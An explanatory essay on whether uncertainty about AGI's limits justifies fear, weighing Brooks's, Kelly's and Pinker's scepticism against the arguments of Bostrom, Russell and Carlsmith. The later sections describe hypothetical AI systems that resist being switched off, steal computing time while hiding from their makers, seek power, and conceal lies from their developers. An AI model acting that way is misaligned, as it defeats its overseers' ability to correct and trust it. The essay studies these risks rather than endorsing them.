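# Does Not Knowing the Limits of Artificial General Intelligence Give a Reason to Fear It?

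## The dispute and the three inferences it mixes together

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that could do about the full range of mental work people can do. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether to fear it, and part of the disagreement concerns how little they know about it. Some people who worry about AGI say the doubters don't understand how powerful it will be. The doubters reply that nobody can know its powers, because nobody knows whether such a machine can exist. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described this exchange from the doubters' side in an October 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review.

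The gravest fears concern superintelligence, a hypothetical machine that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all mental work. People who fear it usually have existential risk in mind, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and lists it separately from AGI. Other writers blur the two. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a sample definition by Suleyman and Bhaskar, who place AGI at the point where a machine performs every human cognitive skill better than the smartest people do, which is close to what Bostrom means by superintelligence.

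Neither term implies unlimited power under these definitions. The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) warns against picturing AGI as all-knowing and all-powerful, though it then applies that picture to superintelligence. Under Bostrom's more modest definition, a superintelligent machine could greatly exceed people at nearly everything and still have limits.

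### Two definitions of AGI

In his essay, Brooks describes AGI as the idea that people will build "autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world". He judged the research of 2017 by two standards, generality and progress towards an independent entity with an ongoing existence, and found that it met neither. A program that could answer any question, but did nothing until somebody asked, would meet only the first standard.

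Brooks had precedent for requiring more than competence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The definition in that book, published in 2007, required "autonomous self-control" and a reasonable degree of self-understanding, along with the ability to solve varied problems and learn new ones.

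Many later definitions no longer require self-control. Burnell and his co-authors at Google DeepMind, including Legg, propose measuring ten cognitive faculties and comparing a system's results with those of a sample of adults. Their list includes planning, under executive functions, but does not require a system to choose its own aims or keep itself running. They treat a system's propensities, such as its tendency to take risks and its fit with human values, as a separate subject for study.

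Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score it on ten equally weighted abilities, and independence is not one of them. Their separate category, "Self-Sustaining AI", is for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, which is very nearly what Brooks means by an independent entity. They say that such a system might arrive before or after AGI.

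Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" scheme doesn't make autonomy a condition of AGI. As Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, it grades autonomy on a separate scale from performance and generality. In principle, a general system could therefore reach the top performance level and still act only when instructed. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the performance thresholds. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one above everybody.

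Whether AGI already exists can depend on how it is defined. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does exist, in the form of large language models, the neural networks trained to predict text that underlie most leading AI systems. They grant that these models do not form their own goals and typically act only when a user sets a task. But they argue that intelligence does not require autonomy, since the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when consulted, would still be intelligent.

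The oracle example is disputed. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a reader named Will Conner objected that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals when it meets new situations, and that the *Nature* comment offers almost no argument against this. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) goes further, arguing that the common definitions already assume agency because they measure intelligence by what an agent achieves. Aguilera Briones tested a claim similar to the *Nature* comment's, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family that counts task performance. He chose and scored the definitions himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the problem more than it measures it.

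When Brooks writes that we have no idea whether AGI can exist, he means an artificial being that keeps operating on its own. A capable chatbot therefore does not refute him, and his doubt about such beings has little bearing on the dangers of a system that is merely very competent. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, Chen and his co-authors hold that growing autonomy adds nothing to a system's intelligence but makes responsible design and shared governance urgent.

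### Three inferences from the same ignorance

The two sides agree about the evidence more than their tone suggests. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, calls the risk from uncontrolled AI undeniable, yet he concedes that the evidence is weaker for future superintelligent systems than for existing ones, since they do not exist and nobody can test them for safety. Brooks says that the properties of AGI are completely unknown. What divides people is the step they take next, and the debate runs three different steps together:

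- Nobody knows of any limit to the machine's power, so it could do anything.
- There is no evidence that the machine can exist, so there is nothing to fear.
- Nobody knows what the machine would be like and the stakes are high, so people should take care.

People could draw all three inferences about an untested bridge. Suppose a new bridge leads into a village and nobody has yet driven anything heavy across it. Trucks from a quarry on the far bank would take the short cut past the school if the bridge could bear them. One villager argues that because nobody has found a load the bridge cannot carry, it will carry trucks of any weight. Her neighbor argues that because nobody has shown it can carry a truck at all, no trucks will come and the village can relax. A third villager says she has no idea what the bridge will carry, but a truck passing the school could kill a child, so the council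 should put up a barrier until an engineer has tested the bridge.

The woman who expects the bridge to carry trucks of any weight and the neighbor who expects it to carry none are both arguing from ignorance. To argue from ignorance is to infer that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. She infers that the bridge can carry any load because nobody has shown that there is a load it cannot carry, and he infers that it cannot carry a truck because nobody has shown that it can. Their conclusions contradict each other, although both rest on the fact that nobody has loaded the bridge. Since the same form of reasoning supports both conclusions, it gives no reason to believe either.

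The same holds when X is "the machine's power has a limit" or "such a machine can exist". Anyone who rejects the inference to unlimited power because of its form must also reject the inference to safety.

Loose wording makes both mistakes easier. "It could do anything" may describe only our knowledge, meaning that we cannot yet rule anything out, which is often true. It may also be a large claim about the machine, that it would be able to do anything. Similarly, "There is nothing to fear" can mean that no danger exists or only that nobody has yet given a good reason for fear. Someone who has defended only the weaker statement can easily come to believe the stronger one.

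The villager who wants a barrier is drawing a conclusion about what to do, not about how strong the bridge is. She needs premises about how bad an accident would be and what harm a barrier would do, which the other two never use. If the lane ran through empty fields, the same ignorance would give her little reason to act. A barrier might also lead to a death if an ambulance needed the bridge to reach the hospital.

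Decision theory has a simple rule for such cases when the numbers are available. Let *p* be the chance of the accident that the barrier would prevent, *L* the loss if it happens, and *c* the cost of the barrier. The barrier is worth its cost when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If the loss is ten thousand times the cost, any chance above one in ten thousand is enough. People don't agree on a value of *p* for AGI, which is one reason some turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against a serious harm before anyone has proved it likely.

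The argument for care can also fail if the loss, *L*, is treated as infinite. Yampolskiy suggests that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against the skeptics. But with an infinite *L*, the rule would justify any precaution with a finite burden, against any catastrophe to which someone assigns a nonzero probability. This is a problem with the value chosen for the loss, and it doesn't show that ignorance and high stakes never justify caution.

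Versions of all three inferences also appear in writing about AI. Brooks says his opponents make the leap to unlimited power, but he doesn't name any of them. In the longer blog post behind the magazine essay, Brooks (2017) says that believers in the Singularity, the idea that AI will start improving itself and take off beyond prediction, happily grant it incredible power because nobody can foresee what would follow. Yampolskiy reprints an example of the leap to safety from a collection of remarks that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks AI researchers will regret making. It argues that machines have never killed millions of humans, "so, by induction, it cannot happen in the future". Yampolskiy himself makes the argument for care when he discusses how fast AGI might become superintelligent. He writes that nobody knows, so it is prudent to be ready for the worst case.

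Brooks is not a clear example of the inference to safety. In the blog post he says that AGI is of course possible in principle and that he would never have gone into the field otherwise. But in his magazine essay he lists an AI that might try to destroy us among the "things that are not going to happen". He bases this mainly on a separate argument, that machines will improve by stages and people will adjust along the way.

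Another remark in Russell's collection shows how mixing the inferences leads to error. According to this remark, concerns about superintelligence are overblown because no physical quantity, including intelligence, can be infinite. That premise refutes the claim that a machine could do anything, but it doesn't weaken the case for care, which doesn't depend on intelligence being infinite.

The same confusion affects disputes over the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence or lose the argument. Brooks in effect places it on those who make claims about AGI's power. He writes that telling him he does not understand how powerful it will be is not an argument. Yampolskiy places it on developers, who in his view must show that their systems are safe, as the makers of any other product must. These demands are compatible, because a person can not be convinced that a machine would be dangerous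 and still refuse to let anyone release it untested. But Yampolskiy also says that the best anyone can hope to show is some non-zero probability of safe behavior, so his demand, read strictly, could never be met and would amount to a ban.

### The participants and where they part

Yampolskiy and Brooks between them record most of the main positions:

- Rodney Brooks thinks AGI possible in principle but much further off than many pundits say.
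- Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2017, argued in the *New York Times* that AI is no existential threat.
- Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher, holds that evolution gave people their drive to control others and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines.
- Stuart Russell compares AI researchers who deny that their field can succeed to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises that the fuel will run out first.
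- Nick Bostrom argues that a machine can be highly intelligent without being benevolent.
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wants developers to prove their systems safe.

They disagree on four questions. The first is what missing evidence shows, and so whether decades of research without an AGI count against the idea or show only that nobody has built one yet. The second is whether AI is still narrow, as Brooks found it in 2017. The third is whether AI can act on its own over time, which Brooks's definition of AGI requires and the competence definitions do not. The fourth is what limits an AGI's power. Brooks insists that everything in the universe has limits, and Yampolskiy can agree, because he takes no comfort in a limit that lies above human capabilities.

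## The case that the feared machine is imaginary

Brooks lists seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI. His case against fearing AGI rests mostly on the one he calls "imagining magic" in his blog post. He starts from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's law that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. He then imagines a time machine that brings Isaac Newton from the late 17th century to present-day Cambridge, into Trinity College Chapel, where the surroundings would not startle him. Somebody there hands him an iPhone.

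Brooks imagines Isaac Newton being shown a phone that plays a film of the English countryside and church music he knows, then displays his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Although Newton invented calculus and showed that white light is a mixture of colors, Brooks thinks he could not give even a rough account of how the phone works or tell what it is unable to do. He would have no reason to suspect that it needs charging, because a prism works forever and he had no science of electricity. After seeing the phone make light without fire, he might think it could also turn lead into gold.

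The argument that Brooks builds on this story has five steps:

1. If a technology is far enough from anything people understand, they cannot tell it from magic.
2. People do not know the limits of something that looks like magic.
3. Claims about its powers are therefore not falsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would show them to be false.
4. AGI is that far away, because nobody has any real idea how to build it.
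5. Claims about how powerful AGI will be therefore rest on faith and not on science.

Brooks thinks talk about AGI tends to end up describing a machine of unlimited power. He adds that nothing in the universe is without limit, so such a machine could not exist.

The third step needs correcting, because people can test claims about a device without knowing how it works. Newton has the phone, so if he claimed that it would glow forever, he could leave it on for a day or two and find out that he was wrong. Claims about AGI are hard to test because there is no AGI to test them on.

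The charge is much stronger as a complaint about how people argue. In an interview with the economist Russ Roberts for Econlib (2018), Brooks describes debates in which he asks whether the machine could really do some particular thing, and his opponents answer that of course it could, and that it could do the next two things as well. Roberts adds that people usually then say the machine will be so smart that it will find a way around its limits. He had once told Bostrom that such a superintelligence resembles God in medieval religion, since anyone who says there is something it cannot do must be wrong by definition. Someone who argues this way can respond to any limit a critic names by saying the machine will overcome it. No experiment could refute him, even after somebody had built an AGI, because he could always appeal to a smarter one.

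Brooks's premise that everything has limits is a claim about AGI, so he cannot also mean literally that AGI's properties are "completely unknown". He can reasonably say that general knowledge of the physical world applies to machines nobody has built. Newton, for example, would have had no idea how a phone worked, but he would have known that it could not lift itself off his palm without pushing against something.

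The two versions of the Newton story differ in a detail that affects the argument. In the blog post, Newton might fail to guess that the phone lets him talk to people anywhere in the world. In the essay for MIT Technology Review, somebody shows him this. Newton can therefore underestimate or overestimate the phone in the blog post, but can only overestimate it in the essay. Yet Brooks begins his seven mistakes with a saying of the futurist Roy Amara, that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, and he thinks they are probably underestimating the long-term prospects of AI. He also quotes another of Clarke's laws, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and admits that he should probably be wary of it himself.

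### Intelligence as a scale with no top

Other sceptics attack the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, like loudness. On this view, mice have a little of it, people have more, and machines could have much more than people, which makes an unlimited machine easy to imagine.

In an essay on "the myth of a superhuman AI", the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) says that the fear of a takeover rests on five assumptions and that no evidence supports any of them. The assumptions are that AI is already getting smarter exponentially, that people will give it general-purpose intelligence like their own, that they can make human intelligence in silicon, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

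Kelly mainly objects to the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and points out that no measurement exists for doing so. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less capable in other ways. Kelly expects AI to develop similarly into many kinds of mind, each better than people at some things but none better at everything. He cites the engineering rule that no design can be the best in every respect, and concludes that specialists will always outperform a mind that does everything.

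That rule compares a general machine with specialized machines, but people who fear AGI compare it with human beings. A pocketknife is a poor saw and a poor screwdriver, but it is better than bare hands at both jobs. Kelly would need to show that a general machine must fall behind people at some things that matter, and the rule doesn't show that.

Kelly argues that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, and that reason is presumably finite too. He then asks what evidence there is that people are not already at or near the maximum. That is a fair question for anyone who assumes that machines could reason far better than people. But his argument establishes only that there is a limit, not where it is. He gives no evidence that people are at the maximum, and his own examples, calculators and search engines, have already passed people in arithmetic and memory.

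Kelly also looked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, with its power doubling at regular intervals. The experts he asked said that they had no measure of intelligence and that progress wasn't exponential anyway. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to reach a human level by 2029, wrote to him that AI advances level by level and that each level takes exponentially more effort than the last. Kelly concluded that effort was growing exponentially but results were not. This finding describes AI in 2017, so it can go out of date, unlike his point about finite quantities.

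The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and in an article adapted from it for *Popular Science*, "We're told to fear robots". He rejects the idea of intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency" and describes it instead as a collection of gadgets, each with the knowledge to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. His distinctive point is that a real thinker has to acquire this knowledge one domain at a time, by proposing explanations and testing them, and that running an algorithm faster does not replace the tests. He contrasts this with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that could calculate the whole future because it knows the position and momentum of every particle. Pinker also called the concept of AGI barely coherent and wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build one. The claim about projects is now out of date, since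 researchers at Google DeepMind publish proposals for measuring progress towards AGI.

*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* by the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis, identifies three assumptions in the book. Davis says Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single value, assumes that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power, and supposes that great intelligence amounts to near-omnipotence. Davis's most original objection is to the second assumption. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans their enormous power over the world. Davis answers that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to people as people stand to mice, and Davis asks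 what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, disputes Davis's account of Bostrom's book in its reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. According to MIRI, Bostrom says that intelligence cannot be infinite and offers his equations only as illustrations. He also notes that growth would slow as a machine approached the physical limits of information processing, if not before, and that one could replace the single scale of intelligence with a profile of many abilities. The reply also bears on Brooks's complaint in the interview that he cannot argue with Bostrom or the writer Sam Harris because they always fall back on a machine more powerful than he can imagine. Bostrom may have done so in conversation, but his book does not describe a machine without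 limits.

Davis anticipated part of this reply. He writes that Bostrom would surely call the single scale a simplification, and adds in a footnote that the supposedly infinite quantity would still have to fit into a finite universe. But he objects that Bostrom's expectation of a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence depends on this simplification and is much weaker without it. MIRI thinks the expectation survives, and quotes a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that never mentions intelligence. Chalmers argues that if people can build a system that programs better than they do, that system should be able to build a still better programmer, and so on, and that other reasoning abilities may well improve along with programming. This version doesn't require a single scale, but it still depends on each improvement making the next one possible, and it doesn't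 guarantee that the series will not stall.

The sceptics disagree about whether speed matters. Davis argues that running a machine faster only saves time, because a machine ten times slower can do all the same things if people are willing to wait. Kelly, who wants to show that a silicon mind cannot simply copy a human one, insists that time makes a huge difference in the real world, often between life and death. Kelly is right about this, because a chess player who gets an hour for each move has a large advantage over an equally skilled opponent who gets a few seconds.

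The best evidence in these essays concerns how slowly things happen outside the machine. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". Biologists cannot speed up a cell's metabolism, so experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a faster chip for itself but then has to get someone to manufacture it. The plant would need enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world and air-locked rooms. Brooks has seen factories still running Windows 3.0, released in 1990, and one large maker of factory control equipment told him that it aims for three software upgrades every twenty years.

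None of this depends on guesses about how an AGI works internally, and MIRI accepts much of it. MIRI grants in its reply that if a breakthrough needed a huge particle accelerator, building the accelerator might limit the machine more than its speed of thought would, and people could keep watch more easily. Kelly still expects AI to speed up discovery significantly. The argument from slow experiments therefore bears mainly on how quickly a machine could gain power, and much less on how much power it could eventually have.

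### Faith and unreliable numbers

Several sceptics compare their opponents to religious believers. Kelly likens the hope for a superhuman AI to the cargo cults of Micronesia, whose followers waited decades for Second World War aircraft to return with more goods. Brooks writes of "techno religion", in which an all-powerful AI replaces God and believers hope to live forever by uploading their minds to a computer.

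The most careful version of this comparison is in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), by Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. They ask what could support beliefs about things that are both important and unseen. A rationalist would want an argument from premises that reason can accept, and an empiricist would want observations. They find neither for the Singularity, the predicted take-off of self-improving AI, and conclude that those who believe in it are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. Philosophers have taken religious fideism such as Kierkegaard's seriously, but Bringsjord and Bringsjord point out that Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz, all believers, thought fideism little better than wishful thinking.

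This is a criticism of the believers, and it would hold even if the Singularity took place, because they would only have guessed correctly. It applies to people who are sure that the Singularity is coming. Believing only that it might come requires far less evidence, and Kelly believes this himself. He ends his essay by saying that we know too little about intelligence to put the chance at zero, although he considers it very small. The comparison with religion also adds little, because a lack of evidence is already enough reason to doubt a belief, and good evidence would support the belief however religious its believers sounded.

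Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, object to forecasters who give a percentage for human extinction by AI, because this makes speculation look like measurement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that existential risks are bound to be somewhat speculative, since by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late. But they argue that governments have to set priorities and, for example, don't spend much effort on the risk of an alien invasion.

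A good probability estimate rests on either records of similar cases or a theory of how the outcome comes about. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from records of thousands of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. A gambler can calculate the odds of a double six without records because he has a theory of how dice fall. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no suitable reference class, because nothing similar enough has ever happened, and no theory from which to calculate the odds. Forecasters are left with their own judgment, which may be worth hearing but doesn't become more reliable when they express it as a number.

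If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above one in ten thousand, as in the bridge example, a forecaster who puts the chance at one in ten will want it, and one who puts it at one in a hundred thousand will not. Without a reference class or a theory, a government cannot tell which forecaster is closer to the truth.

The same objection applies to low estimates, including those of other sceptics. Kelly compares superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, a catastrophe that justifies some prevention but should not govern policy on climate change or city planning. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits, but nobody has comparable evidence for AI, so Kelly's analogy assumes the low probability it is supposed to justify. Confidence in the other direction is no better founded. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*,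 a blog post that finds Kelly's essay unconvincing, calls it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours.

### Brooks's own claims about AGI

Brooks tells his opponents that they cannot know what an unbuilt machine will be like, so it is reasonable to ask how much he claims to know himself. Early in the blog post he writes that AGI is "of course" possible in principle, but in the later passage on magic he writes that we have no idea whether it can exist. The magazine essay contains only the second statement. In place of the first, Brooks says that he would like AGI to exist and that this has always been his motivation for working in the field. He therefore sounds more doubtful in the magazine than in the blog post.

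The two statements are compatible if "can exist" means that people could one day bring it about. Brooks calls AGI possible in principle, then immediately adds that perhaps humans are just not smart enough to work out how to make it. Similarly, a mathematician can be certain that an enormous number has prime factors without knowing whether anyone will ever find them. Brooks's remarks in the Econlib interview support this reading. He compares AI researchers to people who build ladders while onlookers say that they are getting closer to the moon. People have reached the moon, but not by ladder. He thinks that superintelligence may be hundreds of years away.

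This defence works, but it means that Brooks doubts only human ingenuity and the timing, which "no idea whether it can even exist" overstates. The defence also weakens the comparison with magic, because an AGI that is possible in principle is more like the undiscovered prime factors than a phone that turns lead into gold. His evidence for the long delay is largely his own experience. He had worked in AI for about forty years when he gave the interview, and he says that the people who worry have never done that work and do not see how hard each step is. That is true of Bostrom, a philosopher, but not of Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who also worries.

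Brooks also predicts that superintelligence will not take anyone by surprise. He writes that long before there are evil super-intelligences, there will be less intelligent and less belligerent machines, and before those, grumpy machines and merely annoying ones. He expects people to adjust the machines and their own surroundings along the way. In the interview he mocks the idea of a surprise by comparing it to a man coming in from the backyard and telling his wife that he has accidentally built a 747.

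A defender of Brooks can say that this forecast is about engineers and factories, and that there is plenty of evidence about those. The US military began launching GPS satellites in 1978 and first used the system for its intended purpose in 1991. In 1987 a team in Munich led by Ernst Dickmanns got a van to drive itself for 20 kilometers on a public freeway, and thirty years later Brooks could still find no real deployment of self-driving cars. Someone who has watched many machines go from the laboratory into everyday use can say something about how the next one will be adopted without knowing what it will be able to do.

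But the history of deep learning, the technique behind the AI advances of the 2010s, does not fit Brooks's argument well. As he tells it in the interview, researchers had the main ideas in the 1980s, but nearly all of them gave up on the approach. After a few improvements, it suddenly began to work far better from about 2008. It had been one of perhaps a hundred similar ideas in the 1980s, and nobody could tell in advance that it would succeed. Long, slow work came before the jump, as Brooks would expect, but the jump still surprised almost everyone in the field. It led to better speech recognition and image labeling, which are a long way from superintelligence, but it shows that experts used to slow progress may get no warning of a sudden advance. Another weakness is that his sequence of annoying, grumpy and belligerent machines assumes that machines will show their hostility while they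 are still too weak to do much harm.

Brooks makes his remaining prediction only in the blog post. He quotes an unnamed proponent of the view that a machine with the wrong goal could be disastrous. The proponent describes a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which invents incredible technologies and sets about turning all the matter it can reach into paper clips. Brooks replies that no such program could exist in any version of the real world. He argues that a machine smart enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing for the people who had set its goals.

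The best defence of Brooks is that he is reasoning from his opponents' own description of a machine that can outwit humanity, so he does not need to know how the machine works. To outwit people, a machine has to predict what they will do, which is difficult without knowing what they care about and what hurts them. Davis likewise argues that a machine that came across as completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage in manipulating people. Pinker argues that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so a machine clever enough to rewire human brains would not destroy the world through an elementary misunderstanding.

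But a machine could understand the harm and carry on. A con man knows how his victims will feel. The passage Brooks quotes gives the machine a single goal without attributing any lack of understanding to it. MIRI makes the same point in reply to Davis, observing that a person can come to understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. Pinker himself argues, earlier in the same article, that being smart is different from wanting something, so a superintelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. By the same reasoning, it need not want what people want.

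Brooks dismisses attempts to prove mathematically that an AI's goals match ours. He says that large teams working for years cannot prove even a thousand-line program safe from hackers. He is reassured by the example of horses, because people have lived and worked with them for thousands of years without such proofs, even though horses are far stronger than people and have desires of their own. But people manage horses by outthinking them. The comparison would be reassuring about an AGI that was stronger but less clever than people, but the dispute is about one at least as clever as people.

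Davis thinks that if a machine understood human morality, making it follow that morality would not be very difficult technically. He would choose a group of admirable people, now dead, and instruct the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He still calls a general AI potentially dangerous and wants conventional, well-understood programs to run the power grid and control nuclear weapons. He also wants any robot that might try to preserve itself to have an off switch that it cannot block, and suggests that the switch could set off a small grenade inside the robot. He does not object to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, although in 2014 he did not expect such rules to affect anyone's work in the foreseeable future.

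## The case that danger does not require unlimited power

Davis rejects the idea of a near-omnipotent machine and still wants a grenade inside the robot. These positions are consistent, because a machine can be dangerous without being able to do everything, just as a burglar only needs to open the lock on the house he is robbing. Brooks's reminder that everything has limits therefore answers only those arguments for fearing AGI that need a machine without limits, and the best-known books and papers making the case for fear mostly describe machines with limited power.

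### What the main authors assume

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that the first superintelligent machine would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. His reasons for thinking that machines could get so far ahead concern engineering. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith repeats some of Bostrom's figures in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). A neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Light carries signals about a million times faster than nerves do, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. These figures compare only hardware, and a computer might need far more steps than a brain to have the same thought. Still, the advantages are all finite, and they give some reason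 to doubt Kelly's suggestion that people may already be near the maximum of intelligence.

Bostrom also argues that, in principle, a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any ultimate aim. He holds that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because both help achieve almost any goal.

The survival of gorillas now depends on what people decide. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the prospect that we could end up in the same position with machines. People gained this power over gorillas without being omnipotent. Russell also rejects the idea of an all-knowing machine, because to foresee everything it would have to know the exact present state of the world and simulate the future faster than it happens, including itself and billions of human brains. He worries instead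 about the machine's objective. A robot whose task is to fetch coffee cannot do so once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. LeCun's reply that engineers have no reason to build in a drive to dominate doesn't answer this argument, because the robot needs only the task and enough foresight to have a reason to resist being switched off.

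Carlsmith calls the comparison with apes suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice, a point close to Davis's question about the elephant. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, reach the most extreme conclusion, which is the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. They define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and of steering events, at least where human performance leaves substantial room for improvement. They do not suppose that the machine starts out able to do anything it likes. In their illustrative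 story, an AI called Sable has to steal computing time, raise money and hide from its makers before it becomes superintelligent. But their argument does depend on the machine ending up so far ahead that resistance is hopeless, which is much more than Carlsmith's argument requires.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or losing power over people.

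A system could have all these properties and still be worse than people at many other things, so it might not count as an AGI under the competence definitions. It might not meet Brooks's definition either, because Carlsmith allows for systems that plan only after someone gives them a task.

His argument has six steps, listed below with the probability he gives each of being true by 2070. Each estimate after the first assumes that the earlier steps are true.

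| Step | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
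| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numbers like these, and Carlsmith himself calls his subjective and unstable. The steps are more useful than the total because a critic can say which steps he doubts. Brooks thinks the first step is far away, and his confidence that people will adjust their machines as they go counts against the fourth and fifth.

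None of the steps involves unlimited power. Carlsmith warns against confusing "better than human" with "arbitrarily capable", and against assuming that the machines would have every skill that physics allows. Nor does he rely on other things that people often think the fear depends on, such as a sudden leap in ability, a machine that keeps improving itself, or a single machine that rules the world. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless today even though no single person or institution rules the world.

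He also takes the obstacles seriously. A system that outperforms the best individual might still lose to a good organization with good equipment, including other AI systems that do what people want. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Some research needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments, as the sceptics say. For these reasons he thinks people would more likely than not keep control, even after a trillion dollars of damage.

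### How a limited system could gain power

Running many copies of an AI system can make up for limits in its ability. Once a company has trained a system, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Suppose the system is slightly better than the company's best engineer, and the company can run 10,000 copies, each working ten times as fast as a person. In a year they would do as much work as 100,000 engineers. Carlsmith adds that the copies might share information and coordinate much better than groups of people do.

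The figure of 100,000 is too generous, because ten thousand copies of one engineer would have the same blind spots and might all have to wait for the same experiment to finish. But even a tenth of 100,000 would be a formidable workforce, and there would be nothing magical about it. People already know roughly what a company with 10,000 excellent engineers can do.

If people were eager to give such a workforce power, it would not have to seize it. Carlsmith imagines scientists who create chimpanzees cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory and give them food and entertainment in exchange for intellectual work. The chimpanzees do not care about helping anyone and would take power if that got them more food. But they can design vaccines, win elections and earn a billion dollars for their clients. When a pandemic breaks out, somebody will want to use them, and politicians and companies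 that refuse will lose to rivals that accept their help. The chimpanzees may cooperate at first and get their first real opportunity to take power only after people have come to depend on them.

Brooks expects annoying and grumpy machines to give people plenty of warning. Carlsmith agrees that weaker systems would probably misbehave first, and would prefer to see this early, while mistakes are easier to contain. But he doubts the warnings would be enough. Developers who penalize a system for lying may train it to avoid only the lies they can detect. A more capable system could also better predict when people would catch it, so fewer incidents might mean either that the problem had gone away or that the system had become better at hiding it.

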